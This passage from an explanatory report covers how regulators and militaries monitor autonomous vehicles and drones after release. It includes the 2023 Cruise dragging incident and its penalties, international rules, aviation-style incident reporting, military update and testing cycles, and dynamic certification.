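NHTSA can also order a first recall, but only after an investigation, an initial decision and a chance for the company to respond. This can take months or years, and the company can challenge the order in court. NHTSA has no general power to take a fleet off the road immediately. Most companies recall voluntarily long before an order, so the slow procedure usually matters less than it might seem.

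### California's permits

California can act much faster because a company needs the state's permission to operate there. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and full deployment. A company that wants to charge passengers for driverless rides also needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission.

The DMV can suspend a permit immediately if it finds that the cars pose an unreasonable risk to the public. It can also suspend or revoke a permit if the company misrepresents safety information. The company can ask for a hearing, but it cannot operate its cars in the meantime.

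Suspending a fleet also removes cars from places where they drive well. The DMV rewrote its rules in 2025 and 2026 to allow narrower limits, for example on locations, fleet size, speed or weather. Its November 2026 order against Waymo covered only freeways, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

The rewritten rules also require at least 50,000 test miles in each permit stage for ordinary cars, which is too few to show much about injuries. At the human rate in Waymo's comparison, 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, an average driver would have about 0.19 such crashes in 50,000 miles. A system with several times that crash rate could easily complete the stage without one. The requirement can expose frequent mistakes, but the state has to rely on monitoring after release to find rarer ones.

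Since July 2026, a separate state law has let police issue a notice of noncompliance to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. The company must pass the notice to the DMV, so the regulator gets evidence that does not depend on a crash or on the company's own software. Officials can also tell a company to keep its fleet out of an emergency area, and the company then has two minutes to send its cars the instruction.

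### Cruise in October 2023

The DMV used its suspension power against Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, after a crash in San Francisco on the night of 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a woman crossing a street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but also hit her, then stopped. The car's software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and began to pull the car over while she was trapped underneath. The car dragged her about 20 feet and seriously injured her.

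Cruise's staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, when they began to brief officials. They played a video of the crash in several meetings but did not mention the dragging aloud. According to a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, internet problems probably kept some officials from seeing the whole video. The DMV said it did not learn of the car's second movement until another agency mentioned it. Cruise maintained that it had shown the DMV the full recording.

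Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA, and a poor video connection could not explain this omission. The law firm found no deliberate plan to deceive the regulators. It blamed bad judgment and poor leadership, and described managers preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed the Cruise car for the original collision.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later. In November it recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision, and its chief executive resigned.

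The financial penalties came later:

- $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission in 2024
- $1.5 million to NHTSA for the incomplete crash reports
- $500,000 in a criminal case over a false report, under an agreement that deferred prosecution

Together these came to about $2.1 million, a small sum compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on Cruise. The suspension did far more damage. Cruise never restarted its driverless taxi service, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024.

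Cruise's car had recorded the event, and staff had watched the video within hours. But the account regulators received left out the most important fact, and without it they could not have known that the software's response to a collision needed repair. The current NHTSA order might not prevent a repeat, because the company still writes the description. Requiring companies to submit the raw video after any serious injury would make such an omission harder.

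### The UN regulation and the European Union

Many countries outside the United States use type approval, in which an authority examines a type of vehicle before the manufacturer may sell it. The new UN regulation on automated driving, No. 185, adds duties that continue after approval. Manufacturers must report critical and significant occurrences, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

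These reports matter more than they would under an ordinary car regulation. A Japanese official who helped lead the drafting explained that this regulation relies more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on fixed tests with a pass mark (meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). An authority that approves a system largely on the strength of an argument needs evidence from the road to check that argument.

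The regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of it on 30 July, giving them six months to object, and it will be adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. A parallel global technical regulation is open to countries without type approval, including the United States. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country decides whether to put the global regulation into national law, so it does not bind American companies by itself.

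Officials were already discussing amendments in October. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists European Commission proposals for a recovery plan when a whole fleet fails, clearer thresholds for reportable occurrences, and confidentiality rules. British officials pointed out that the definition of a critical occurrence was logically inconsistent, so two manufacturers could report the same kind of event differently.

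The Commission also wants leading indicators, the kind of data NHTSA has declined to collect. It tested two on recordings of human drivers that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. These results are promising, but indicators that work for distracted people may not work equally well for software.

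The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles (available on EUR-Lex) requires manufacturers to show that the automated system is free of unreasonable risk throughout its lifetime, to have a safety management system, and to report on safety in service. Under the EU's general vehicle approval law, national authorities can restrict or recall dangerous vehicles, and the Commission can fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle. Individual countries still decide where and how driverless services may operate.

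An older UN regulation, No. 157, covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver is free to look away. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), written by BMW engineers, states that the regulation requires BMW to monitor its customers' cars for unexpected behaviour. It reports that BMW's system is performing within expected norms but gives no mileage or event counts. The approval authority may have seen more data, but readers can't check the claim. Authorities in other countries may also be poorly informed. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) describes a proposal to require authorities to upload reports of critical incidents to a shared database within 14 days.

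### Britain and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further than American law in punishing a lack of candour. A company that wants its cars authorised as self-driving must take responsibility for how they drive. If it withholds safety information or gives false information, it commits a crime, and so may the senior manager responsible. The sentence is heavier if the deception leads to a death or serious injury. Under such a law, individual managers could risk prison for an account like the one Cruise gave.

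The Act also lets the government suspend or withdraw an authorisation. It provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them rather than to assign blame. Most of this still needed detailed regulations in late 2026, and the government planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027. A separate part of the Act covers permits for passenger services, which the government wanted to use for pilot schemes from spring 2026.

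China controls software updates themselves more tightly. Manufacturers must register updates with the industry ministry before releasing them, and updates that change automated driving at Level 3 or above need its approval. Rules from February 2025 forbid manufacturers from using updates to hide defects, and repairs sent over the air must still go through the recall process. A compulsory technical standard for software updates has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) lists requirements for managing updates in the EU, China and Japan, but none in the United States.

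Requiring a regulator to approve updates can stop bad ones, but it also delays good ones, as a slow staged rollout does. The regulator can limit the harm from this delay by fast-tracking urgent repairs or by restricting the fleet during the review.

| Rules | What the regulator can do after release | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US federal law | Demand crash reports and data, and order a recall after an investigation | In force |
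| California | Restrict, suspend or revoke a permit | In force |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Require reports from service and review the approval | Open to objections until the end of January 2027 |
| EU regulation of 2022 | Restrict or recall vehicles | In force |
| Britain's 2024 Act | Suspend or withdraw authorisation, and prosecute for false information | Passed, with the full system planned for 2027 |
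| China's update rules | Approve or refuse changes to automated driving, and order recalls | In force |

### How aviation combines orders with confidential reports

Aviation authorities can order every operator of an aircraft type to correct a fault by issuing an airworthiness directive, which makes it illegal to fly an affected aircraft until the operator has done the required work. Car owners in the United States can usually keep driving a recalled car without repairing it, which is one reason recalls of private cars take so long to complete.

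On 30 October 2025, an Airbus A320 flown by the US airline JetBlue suddenly lost altitude, injuring several people. Airbus found that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer. On 28 November the European regulator ordered operators to correct the problem before the next passenger flight. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, and most only had to be returned to an earlier version of the software. By 1 December fewer than 100 still needed the correction.

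A directive makes a fleet safer only if the remedy it orders works. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, US regulators issued an emergency directive that told pilots how to respond to the fault. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia four months later, and authorities around the world then grounded the type.

Alongside these orders, aviation has ways to report mistakes in confidence. Since 1976, US pilots and controllers have been able to send reports to NASA, which removes the names. NASA has no power to punish anyone, which makes it easier to trust with an embarrassing report. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) will generally not punish a pilot for an unintentional violation reported within ten days, unless it involves an accident or a crime. Airlines also analyse routine flight data and contribute it to a shared programme, and the FAA does not normally use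 that data to penalise them.

Confidential data can still go unused. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The FAA had not acted on data that already showed the risk. Accident investigators found that airliners and helicopters had come close to each other there 15,214 times in just over three years, including 85 times when they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

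### Should road fleets share incident data?

Robotaxi companies all have to handle school buses, dead traffic lights and closed lanes. If one company discovers that its cars misjudge a particular arrangement of cones, the others could test their own cars on that arrangement before the cars encounter it on the road. A new company would benefit most, because it has driven the fewest miles.

*My Precious Crash Data* (2025) reports interviews with 12 employees of autonomous vehicle companies about why companies rarely share safety data. The employees saw knowledge about safety as a competitive advantage and preparing the data as expensive. Sharing was contentious even between teams in the same company. A rival can learn from a set of difficult events which problems a company has found and how it classifies them. Twelve interviews cannot show how common these views are, but the incentive is easy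 to understand, because a company that shared rare events it had spent years collecting would help competitors that had not done that work.

Airlines face less of this conflict. Many of them fly the same types of aircraft, so one airline's fault report can apply directly to another's fleet. Robotaxi companies write their own software, so a bug in Waymo's priority rules may not exist in another company's cars. It is still worth it for other companies to test the situation that exposed the bug, which suggests that companies should share descriptions of scenes before software records or raw sensor data.

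Sharing reports also carries legal risks. An injured person's lawyer could use a shared report to argue that a company knew of a danger and left its cars on the road. Shared video may identify passengers and bystanders, and competition law can restrict what rivals tell one another. A trusted third party could reduce these risks by removing names, locations and faces. Carmakers already send driver-assistance data to a partnership with NHTSA, where the non-profit MITRE runs the programme and combines the data for studies. Competitors will therefore share some safety data under the right conditions, although data on automatic braking are less sensitive than records of a robotaxi's worst mistakes.

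Legal protection would probably persuade more companies to take part, but it could also hide evidence from victims and the public. Aviation excludes accidents from this protection, which is a workable limit for cars too. Companies could report near misses in confidence but would have to report crashes, mileage and violations to the regulator, which would make them public. Without compulsory public reporting, a company could tell its competitors about a dangerous fault while keeping it from other road users.

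## Military systems: monitoring without a reliable link

Waymo can look up the software on every car, contact the cars while they drive and call them back to a depot, but an army often can't do any of this. A military drone may be out of contact for its whole mission, and it may never return. If engineers find a dangerous fault during such a mission, they cannot order the drone to stop, so any limit on its behaviour must be installed before it leaves.

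### Why military fleets are harder to monitor

Many commercial tools for monitoring and retraining AI assume a constant, fast connection. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the Department of the Air Force (DAF), found that US air forces lack such a connection in most places where they operate, especially in a conflict. Russian forces stop Ukrainian drones mainly through electronic warfare, according to Defense Daily's *Lessons from Ukraine*. They jam radio links, disrupt the data that drones send back and feed the drones false satellite positions. Crews may also turn off their own radios, because an enemy can locate a transmitter.

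A different problem in peacetime is that the machines spend most of their time parked. Suppose an army has 40 driverless vehicles that each run for five hours a week. Together they would run for 10,400 hours in a year. A fleet of 4,000 robotaxis, each driving ten hours a day, collects that many in about six hours. By the rule of three, a year without a particular failure would show only that it happens less often than about once in 3,500 hours. Most of those hours would also come from exercises, which may not resemble a war.

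An enemy deliberately changes the conditions in which a system operates. Russia has fitted jammers to some of its Shahed attack drones to disrupt Ukraine's interceptor drones, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones*. Early results look mixed, but any such change can make older evidence misleading. If an interceptor succeeded in 900 of its first 1,000 missions but only 3 of the next 10, its overall success rate would still be 89 per cent. At the old rate, a result that bad would occur by chance in only about one in 110,000 sets of ten missions. Units therefore need to track recent missions separately.

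Soldiers also alter their equipment. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* describes engineers embedded with Ukrainian forces who work with private developers and constantly refine the radio and fibre-optic links that control drones. This helps units respond quickly, but two drones with the same software may then have different radios, and the manufacturer's records may match neither.

Secrecy limits who can examine recordings, because they may reveal where a unit was, what its sensors can detect and which kinds of jamming work against it. Engineers may need a security clearance and a secure room to open a recording, and an ally that uses the same drone may never see it.

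### What US rules require after fielding

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) contains binding rules on the operational testing of autonomous and AI-enabled systems. Operational testing means trying out a system in realistic conditions with the kind of people who will use it. The manual extends this work beyond fielding, the point at which units receive the equipment. It sets these duties:

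- The programme manager must plan for the period after fielding and set criteria that trigger new operational tests.
- The test strategy must include a plan for monitoring the system, to identify changes in its design or surroundings that may require more testing.
- The strategy must also list the measures that testers will need to check again as sensors, data and threats change.
- Test organisations must support monitoring of the fielded system, for example through automatic alerts and a way to return to an earlier version. They must also make it possible to detect data drift promptly, which means noticing when the system's inputs no longer resemble its training data.

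Each programme sets its own criteria for retesting, so one may retest after a change that another accepts without testing. The manual also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, until test procedures for them mature.

A separate policy, Directive 3000.09, governs autonomy in weapons. Its 2023 version requires regression tests after a weapon's software changes, to confirm that critical safety features still work. In June 2026 President Trump told the Pentagon to revise the directive within 90 days and "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to Senator Ruben Gallego's office. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline.

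The Pentagon must notify Congress of any change to the directive within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. It must also report each waiver within 30 days, with the reasons and expected duration, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the department has told the public little about which weapons have gone through the directive's review process.

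### What the advisory documents add

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which is not a directive, covers testing from early simulation to operational use and recommends continuous testing and runtime monitors. It notes that when no human controls a machine, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the people who design, develop and test it. This is a good reason to keep those people involved after fielding.

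The Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the Secretary of Defense independent advice, wants testing to continue after systems enter service. In *Test and Evaluation* (2024), the board observed that testing often ends after operational tests, although people learn a great deal about a system later. It recommended collecting data and user feedback from training and operations, and storing data from fielded systems in a shared repository.

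In 2023 the National Academies found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing and sustaining AI systems. The Pentagon's operational test office published no formal guidance on testing AI until Manual 5000.101 in 2024.

*Safe and Effective* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), treats assurance as work that continues throughout a system's life. Most of the recommendations in its summary concern design, contracts and testing before fielding. One would also help after fielding by requiring contractors to disclose which parts of a system use AI techniques that are hard to assure. Engineers investigating a fault would then know whether to suspect a trained network.

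### Cuts at the Pentagon's test office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the testing of US weapons independently of the armed services that buy them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the director's office. He argued that it did redundant work and slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*.

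*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. A letter to Hegseth from two members of Congress, published by the U.S. Senate (2026), quotes the audit's figures: authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, and programmes on the oversight list fell from 265 to 173. The number of programmes per civilian post therefore rose from about two to nearly six. Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* gives a lower starting figure of 94 employees, probably because some authorised posts were vacant.

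Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. A halt to a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. According to the letter, only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track purchasing route were on the oversight list in February 2026. The test office issued Manual 5000.101 and now has far fewer people to check that programmes do what it requires.

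Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the office had removed all its public reports from its website. The reports had described faults in major weapons, so outsiders lost an easy way to check whether those faults had been fixed.

GAO had separately made 13 recommendations on modernising weapons testing, including repeated rounds of testing and continuing input from users. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. By August 2026 it had addressed none of them, according to the letter.

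### Recording and recovering the evidence

Without a link, a vehicle has to store its own monitoring data. The National Academies concluded that the Air Force must plan for this storage when it sets a system's requirements, because the sensors and controls have to record data in a form that engineers can use for retraining. On a small drone, storage and computing compete with the battery and payload for weight and power.

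Many attack drones fly one way, and their recordings are lost on impact. Recordings from drones that return can make a serious fault look rarer than it is, because the fault may stop a drone from returning. Suppose a fault affects 20 of 100 flights. Crews lose 15 of those drones, along with 10 of the other 80. They recover 75 recordings, of which 5 show the fault, so they would estimate that it affects 7 per cent of flights instead of 20 per cent.

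A short message sent before contact ends can reduce this bias. A 200-byte message can hold the software version, the position and the latest alarms, and takes 0.16 seconds to send even over a slow link of 10 kilobits per second. But any transmission may help the enemy find the drone, so crews need to be able to turn these messages off.

An enemy may also recover a crashed drone and study it. Encrypting the drone's recordings makes them harder to read. Erasing them after a crash is safer, but then the drone's own engineers cannot learn from them if they reach the wreck first.

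When a vehicle returns, its crew can copy the data by cable. Sending 500 gigabytes over a link of 10 megabits per second would take more than four and a half days, so it is often quicker to carry a storage drive to the engineers. The National Academies suggested that trained staff near the front should also retrain and retest models on local computers, then pass the updates to a central system when they can. But several units may retrain the same model in different ways, and somebody then has to choose which version to keep.

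### Reproducing a fault that may be an attack

Engineers first have to work out whether the software failed. If a drone drifts off course, it may have a navigation fault, or the enemy may have fed it false satellite positions. A recording from the drone's motion sensors helps to distinguish the two. If it shows straight flight while the satellite position jumps sideways, interference is more likely than a fault in the steering software.

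The next step is to recreate the jamming in a laboratory or on a test range. The Defense Science Board notes that detailed models of enemy systems often take years to develop. Engineers can make a rough copy sooner from recorded signals, but by then the enemy may have changed the jammer.

Simulation can also hide problems that appear as soon as people are involved. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested a dogfighting program that beat a human pilot in a simulator. When DARPA moved the program to a real aircraft with safety pilots on board, they kept switching it off because of the novel manoeuvres that had looked promising in simulation. Josh Wallin, who wrote the CNAS report, described the case in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*.

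Engineers also need to know exactly which parts and software version the unit's drone had, including any radio the unit fitted itself. If the drone records these at start-up, engineers don't have to guess.

### Approving a change and delivering it

The National Academies recommended a short operational test before units receive any substantive update to a system whose failure could endanger people or a mission. Testers could run the test on a digital twin, a detailed computer model of the system. The amount of testing would depend on how much the update changed, and later updates would usually need less than early ones.

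The Defense Science Board would also vary the tester's role according to how quickly the software has to change:

| Task | Time available for an update | What the tester does |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising major enemy vehicles | Long, because the targets rarely change | Checks each update independently |
| Countering roadside bombs | Days or hours | Reviews the results of automated tests |
| Electronic warfare that reacts to enemy signals | Less than a human's reaction time | Tests the limits on the software in advance |

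In the electronic warfare example, the software adapts during the mission, so nobody can approve each change. The board proposes fixed limits on the software's inputs and outputs, and an alert when it receives data unlike its training data.

The Department of Defense manual also requires independent test data that developers never see, including examples that differ from the training data. A unit that needs an update overnight can have it tested this way only if testers have already prepared the data.

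The approved update then has to reach units that may be out of contact. They can receive it by courier or the next time they connect, and a drone can check the file's signature offline. Suppose that each day a tenth of the units still waiting receive the update. Half have it after about a week, but 23 per cent still lack it after two weeks, and reaching 95 per cent takes 29 days. If the enemy changes its jamming every two weeks, nearly a quarter of the units will still be waiting for the previous update when the jamming changes again.

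Until every drone has the update, drones running different versions may misinterpret one another's messages. Commanders can reduce this risk by updating one whole unit at a time, which also serves as a staged rollout. Each unit should keep a copy of the previous version, because it may be unable to download one if the new version fails.

### How fast Ukraine changes its drones

The best-known examples of rapid updates come from the war in Ukraine, although the published times are rough. Defense Daily describes battlefield systems that need updates within days. Oleksandr Yakovenko, founder of the Ukrainian drone maker TAF Industries, said in 2026 that Ukrainian firms work in weekly cycles, while European companies need three to five years to certify even minor upgrades. Yakovenko has a commercial interest in the comparison, and the weekly figure seems to cover a drone's whole design as well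 as its software. According to GIS Reports, Russia appears to develop new ideas more slowly but mass-produces those that work.

A one-week cycle leaves no time for the separate development and operational tests that US weapons traditionally go through, so combat becomes a large part of the test. Evidence about rare failures suffers most. If a developer fits 50 test flights into the week and none fails, the failure rate could still be as high as 6 per cent by the rule of three. A fault that appears in 1 of every 1,000 flights would have only a 5 per cent chance of showing up in those 50 flights. Yakovenko's company makes up to 100,000 drones a month, and the fault would affect about 100 in a batch of that size.

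An army may accept 100 more missed targets among cheap drones that often fail anyway, but it would be far less willing to accept 100 drones turning back towards their own crews. The same week of testing can therefore be enough for one kind of fault and far too little for another.

Combat results also make it hard to tell whether an update worked. If more drones reach their targets afterward, the reason may be the new software, better crews or a broken Russian jammer.

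### Does every update need a fresh test?

Retired general Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, expects some military AI to need updates within hours or days. Without them, he said at CNAS, an enemy could make the software "worse than not having AI in the first place". He questioned whether every update should go back to a central test facility during a war, and suggested training people to test AI within their own units, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

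The Defense Science Board also criticised testing tied to fixed programme milestones. It found that one air operations programme could have delivered software to users much faster than its formal reviews allowed. According to a paper from the Australian Army Research Centre, countries willing to speed up their innovation cycle are best placed to keep an advantage over powerful rivals.

Delaying an update can greatly reduce the number of successful missions. Suppose a new jammer reduces a unit's successful missions from 60 a day to 30. An update should restore the figure to 60, but has a 1 in 10 chance of being faulty and lowering the figure to 10. Releasing the update immediately gives an average of 55 successes a day, or 25 more than waiting. A week of testing before release would therefore mean about 175 fewer successful missions.

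This calculation counts only missions, so it leaves out the possibility that a faulty update kills friendly troops or civilians, which no number of extra successes cancels out. It also assumes a war; in peacetime a week's delay loses no missions, so there is much less reason to skip a test.

Supporters of independent testing also note that Congress created the Pentagon's test office in 1983 after scandals that included malfunctioning M16 rifles in Vietnam and test failures of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, according to the letter published by the U.S. Senate. A developer wants to deliver a product and a commander wants to use it, so both have reasons to accept weak results. Staff at the test office told GAO that the recent cuts make troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. Gallego (2026) raised similar concerns about the revision of Directive 3000.09 and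 asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it shortened testing. Even Shanahan warned that rushing to beat China could produce systems that fail in battle.

The main advocates of speed still want testing, only faster, so the two sides are closer than they first appear. The Defense Science Board recommended separating safety-critical functions from the rest of the software, so that the rest could change quickly while the critical parts went through more intensive tests. A unit could then install a new radio setting overnight, but a change to how a weapon recognises targets would need an independent test.

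Deciding which changes are safety-critical is hard. A radio update that looks minor could delay an operator's order to abort an attack. Someone other than the developer should therefore decide which changes can take the fast route, and should do so before a war makes every change urgent.

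## How much testing can be left until after release

No company can drive hundreds of millions of test miles before every release, so some safety claims will always depend partly on evidence collected after release. Companies, regulators and the public disagree about which claims must be proven beforehand.

### Claims that need evidence before release

Before each safety-relevant change to software, hardware or operations, Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox estimates how many miles its cars will drive per collision, per injury and per death (Zoox, 2026). The estimate combines the risks from the driving software, the vehicle and the remote staff, and must meet a target based on human crash records. Very rare emergencies barely affect the estimate, so Zoox tests them separately in simulation, where its software must do at least as well as a competent human driver.

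Zoox started with a small fleet and compared its record with these predictions, according to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026). Zoox vice president Qi Hommes said that 3 million miles of driving had given the company high confidence in the predictions. That confidence may be justified for injuries but not for deaths. At the human rates quoted earlier, average drivers would have about 11 injury crashes in 3 million miles but only 0.03 deaths. Eleven crashes are enough to reveal a large difference, but Zoox's estimate for deaths depends almost entirely on simulation and other tests. The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings, three weeks after recalling every robotaxi* (2026) points out that Zoox has published neither its exact target nor its current figure, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

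Tests of separate components can supply some of the missing evidence. BMW's *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* gives the example of a car that brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero times, once and twice. Engineers estimate their failure rates as 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002, because even a sensor that has never failed might do so. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two miss the same pedestrian is about:

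(1 × 2 + 1 × 3 + 2 × 3) / 1,002² ≈ 0.000011, or 1 in 91,000

To support the same estimate by testing only the whole car, engineers would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure.

The saving disappears if the sensors do not fail independently. If fog blinded two of them at once in 1 of every 1,000 encounters, the car would fail about 90 times as often as the engineers had calculated. Recordings from cars in service can show how often two sensors miss the same person. A company can therefore test before release whether its cars handle the dangers it can foresee, then use field data to check the assumptions behind those tests.

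### Dynamic certification

Certification is usually a single decision about a finished product. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) proposes approving a system for particular pairs of use and context, such as delivering parcels in a suburb. Regulators and designers would add pairs as evidence accumulated and remove those that proved unsafe. US drug regulators do something similar when they approve a drug for limited uses first and broader ones later.

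Bakirtzis and colleagues use the example of a delivery drone that has to stay connected to a wireless network. If it loses the connection it lands where it is, and it might come down on a delivery robot. Testing has three stages:

1. **Early-phase testing** takes place in a laboratory or on a computer. Engineers model the streets as a grid, with one probability that the drone loses its connection and another that it regains it. They do not know either value yet, so they assume that the two are equal. Under that assumption, the drone delivers its parcel without an incident at least 93 per cent of the time.
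2. **Transitional testing** takes place in realistic simulations or a controlled area, such as an industrial park with little traffic. Engineers deliberately put the drone in difficult conditions to find out where it fails. If they discover that the two probabilities differ, they return to the first stage and recalculate.
3. **Confirmatory testing** takes place in real service, limited to the approved pairs. Engineers monitor the drone closely at first and less closely as they learn how it behaves.

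The engineers might then approve the drone only where its chance of losing the connection is at most 15 per cent. A suburb might meet this limit even if a city does not, because concrete buildings weaken the signal. To use the drone in the city, the company could fit a better radio, add signal towers or have the drone land only on roofs. In the model, roof landings work however unreliable the connection is, but the drone may have to wait a long time for the robot to move.

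The 93 per cent figure illustrates the method and would be far too low for a real service. At 10,000 deliveries a day, it would allow up to 700 failures. An approval may have to define its context by weather and season as well as place. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* considers a car that stays in the same city while the season changes, which can make its earlier record less relevant.

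The *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025), from the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), applies similar reasoning to robotaxi permits. It proposes five stages, from testing with a safety driver to full commercial service, with limits on fleet size, area, hours and weather. To advance, a company would have to meet standards for collisions, unplanned stops and obstruction of emergency crews, among other measures. SFCTA also wants the data behind these decisions to be open to public review.

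### How field evidence changes a safety case

After release, a safety performance indicator can show that a claim in the safety case no longer holds. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of driverless trucks that are allowed on motorways except in heavy snow. The claim is that the trucks recognise heavy snow, and the indicator is the share of heavy snowfalls they miss.

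If that share crosses its threshold, engineers look for the cause. They may find that they based the threshold on a wrong assumption and need to recalculate it. But if the trucks do miss too much snow, the company has to improve their sensors or narrow the operational design domain, for example by keeping the trucks off the road when snow is forecast. Engineers then rewrite that part of the safety case, and the company can lift the restriction once new evidence supports the original claim.

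Recalculating the threshold is open to abuse, because a company could relax it to make any failed claim true again. Someone outside the engineering team should therefore approve the new threshold, and the restriction should stay in place until they do.

Good results are weaker evidence than bad ones. According to *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), a long period without a crossing supports a claim only indirectly, through periodic reviews or expert judgement. Companies should therefore be quicker to restrict a system than to expand its use. Deciding in advance what will trigger a restriction also saves time. In BMW's framework, a team analyses customers' emergency manoeuvres around the clock and has preset criteria for shutting the system down wherever incidents cluster.

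Zoox went through a similar sequence in 2026. On 20 June one of its robotaxis, which was empty, drove into an active fire scene in Las Vegas that heavy smoke had hidden. It braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped, then reversed with guidance from remote staff. Zoox found no similar event in its records. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox's safety committee decided on a recall on 7 July. All 105 of the company's robotaxis had the fault. Zoox strengthened its measures for keeping cars away from fires and released new software on 15 July, 25 days after the event.

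Zoox gave two different accounts of when the extra restriction began. In its first report, it listed the restriction among the work done between 22 June and 8 July. In the updated report that NHTSA received on 16 July, it dated the restriction to after the recall decision. If the second account is right, the cars drove for at least 17 days with only the earlier precautions. Zoox named no indicator or threshold in either report, so outsiders cannot tell whether the event formally invalidated a claim in its safety case.

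### The case for releasing early

Waiting for more evidence also carries a risk, because people continue to die in crashes that safer cars might prevent. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND estimated how many people would die on US roads if autonomous cars went on sale once they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver, and how many would die if regulators waited until the cars were 75 or 90 per cent safer.

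They ran 500 scenarios, varying how quickly people bought the cars, how quickly the cars improved, how much people drove and whether ordinary cars also became safer. In the long run, waiting never led to fewer deaths, and in some scenarios it cost more than half a million lives. Early release also saved more lives in the short run under nearly all conditions, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of the scenarios:

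| | Release when 10% safer | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Cars are nearly perfect | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars drive 80% of US miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The cars become nearly perfect only five years apart, so most of the difference probably comes from starting to replace human drivers 20 years earlier. The first cars would save few lives themselves, and nearly all the benefit comes later, when the cars are better and more common. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues report 39,345 deaths on US roads in 2024. If autonomous cars had driven 1 per cent of the miles and been 10 per cent safer than human drivers, they would have prevented about 39 of those deaths.

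The argument therefore depends on whether cars must be widely used to improve. Kalra and Groves thought it implausible that they could improve rapidly otherwise. But Waymo reached its low rate of injury crashes after its driverless cars had covered, in total, less than a ten-thousandth of the distance Americans drive in a year. It still needed public roads. Its experience supports releasing small fleets early more than it supports selling millions of cars that are only slightly safer than people.

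A fleet whose true death rate was 10 per cent lower than the human rate would need to drive about 22 billion miles to have an even chance of showing this with 95 per cent confidence. Waymo would take more than a century to drive that far at its mid-2026 pace. Showing a 10 per cent reduction in injury crashes would take only about 65 million miles, so a company would have to rely on injuries and assume that deaths fell too.

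Kalra warned that one crash could cause a backlash that halted the industry and cost more lives than waiting, and concluded that the right time for release was probably between the two policies. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse had co-founded Nuro, a company developing autonomous vehicles, and said that this had not influenced the research.

### Consent and harm to bystanders

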